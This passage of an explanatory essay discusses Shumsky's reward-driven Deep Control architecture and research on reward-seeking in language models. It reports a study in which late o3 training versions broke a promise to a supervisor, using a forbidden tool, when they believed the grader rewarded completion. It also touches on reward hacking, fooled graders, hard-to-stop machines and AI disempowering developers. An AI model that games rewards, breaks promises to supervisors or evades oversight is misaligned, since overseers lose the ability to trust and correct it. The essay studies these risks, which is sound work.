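Shumsky writes that a machine with this architecture could be said to have free will, because it carries out only its own plans, which it forms in the top, motivational layer. Its owner sets it on a particular task by raising the reward for that task, which changes its motivation, rather than by giving it orders.

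This freedom is limited, because whoever sets the rewards shapes the values by which the machine chooses. Changing the rewards is also a slow way to steer the machine, if the value rule is the only way to do it. Suppose the machine values task A at 1.0 and task B at 0.5, and the owner raises the reward for B so that its value will eventually settle at 1.5. With α = 0.1, the machine has to carry out B seven times before it values B above A, and until then it has a reason to prefer A. An order to stop would have to compete in the same way, and Shumsky does not describe any command that overrides the rewards.

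A more serious worry is that a machine may learn to pursue the reward itself instead of what its owner meant the reward to encourage. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 language model saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding job in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and cannot finish without it.

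The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap due to the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In tests of coding style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

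This partly supports Shumsky. Beliefs about reward greatly changed the late model's behaviour, so reward can be a powerful way to steer a machine. But the model followed the grader even where it believed that its developers wanted the opposite. Reward gives an owner control only as far as it matches what the owner wants, and increasing a badly chosen reward makes matters worse. For example, a warehouse robot that earns points for each parcel it scans might scan the same parcel twice, and doubling the points would strengthen that incentive.

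The evidence does not apply directly to Deep Control. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader or the reward process and acts on its beliefs about them, and they note that a system can collect high rewards without doing so. A one-layer ADAM balancing a pole surely does not represent a grader, but one with many layers might learn to. Deep Control is designed to maximise expected reward, and the reward is one of the inputs it learns to predict. The better it modelled the world, the more likely it would be to represent the people who set the reward.

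Such a machine would arguably be easier to live with than one with stranger aims. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended motives such as reward-seeking may well take little to satisfy. If developers satisfy them, the AI has less to gain from disempowering the developers, and it loses what they give it if they notice it acting dangerously. This approach would suit a machine that its owner can influence only through rewards. But it depends on the owner noticing dangerous behavior, and Højmark and colleagues worry most about situations where nobody is grading or the grader is easy to fool.

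Shumsky's papers on Deep Control do not address these worries. His publisher says he prefers human-like social instincts, which is the closest he comes to a reply. The architecture could accommodate instincts, since Pivovarov and Shumsky describe the basal ganglia as weighing hunger, fear and curiosity along with the cortex's forecasts. They left such drives out of MARTI-5 because the Atari games do not require them, and no published version of Deep Control has a drive that concerns other people.
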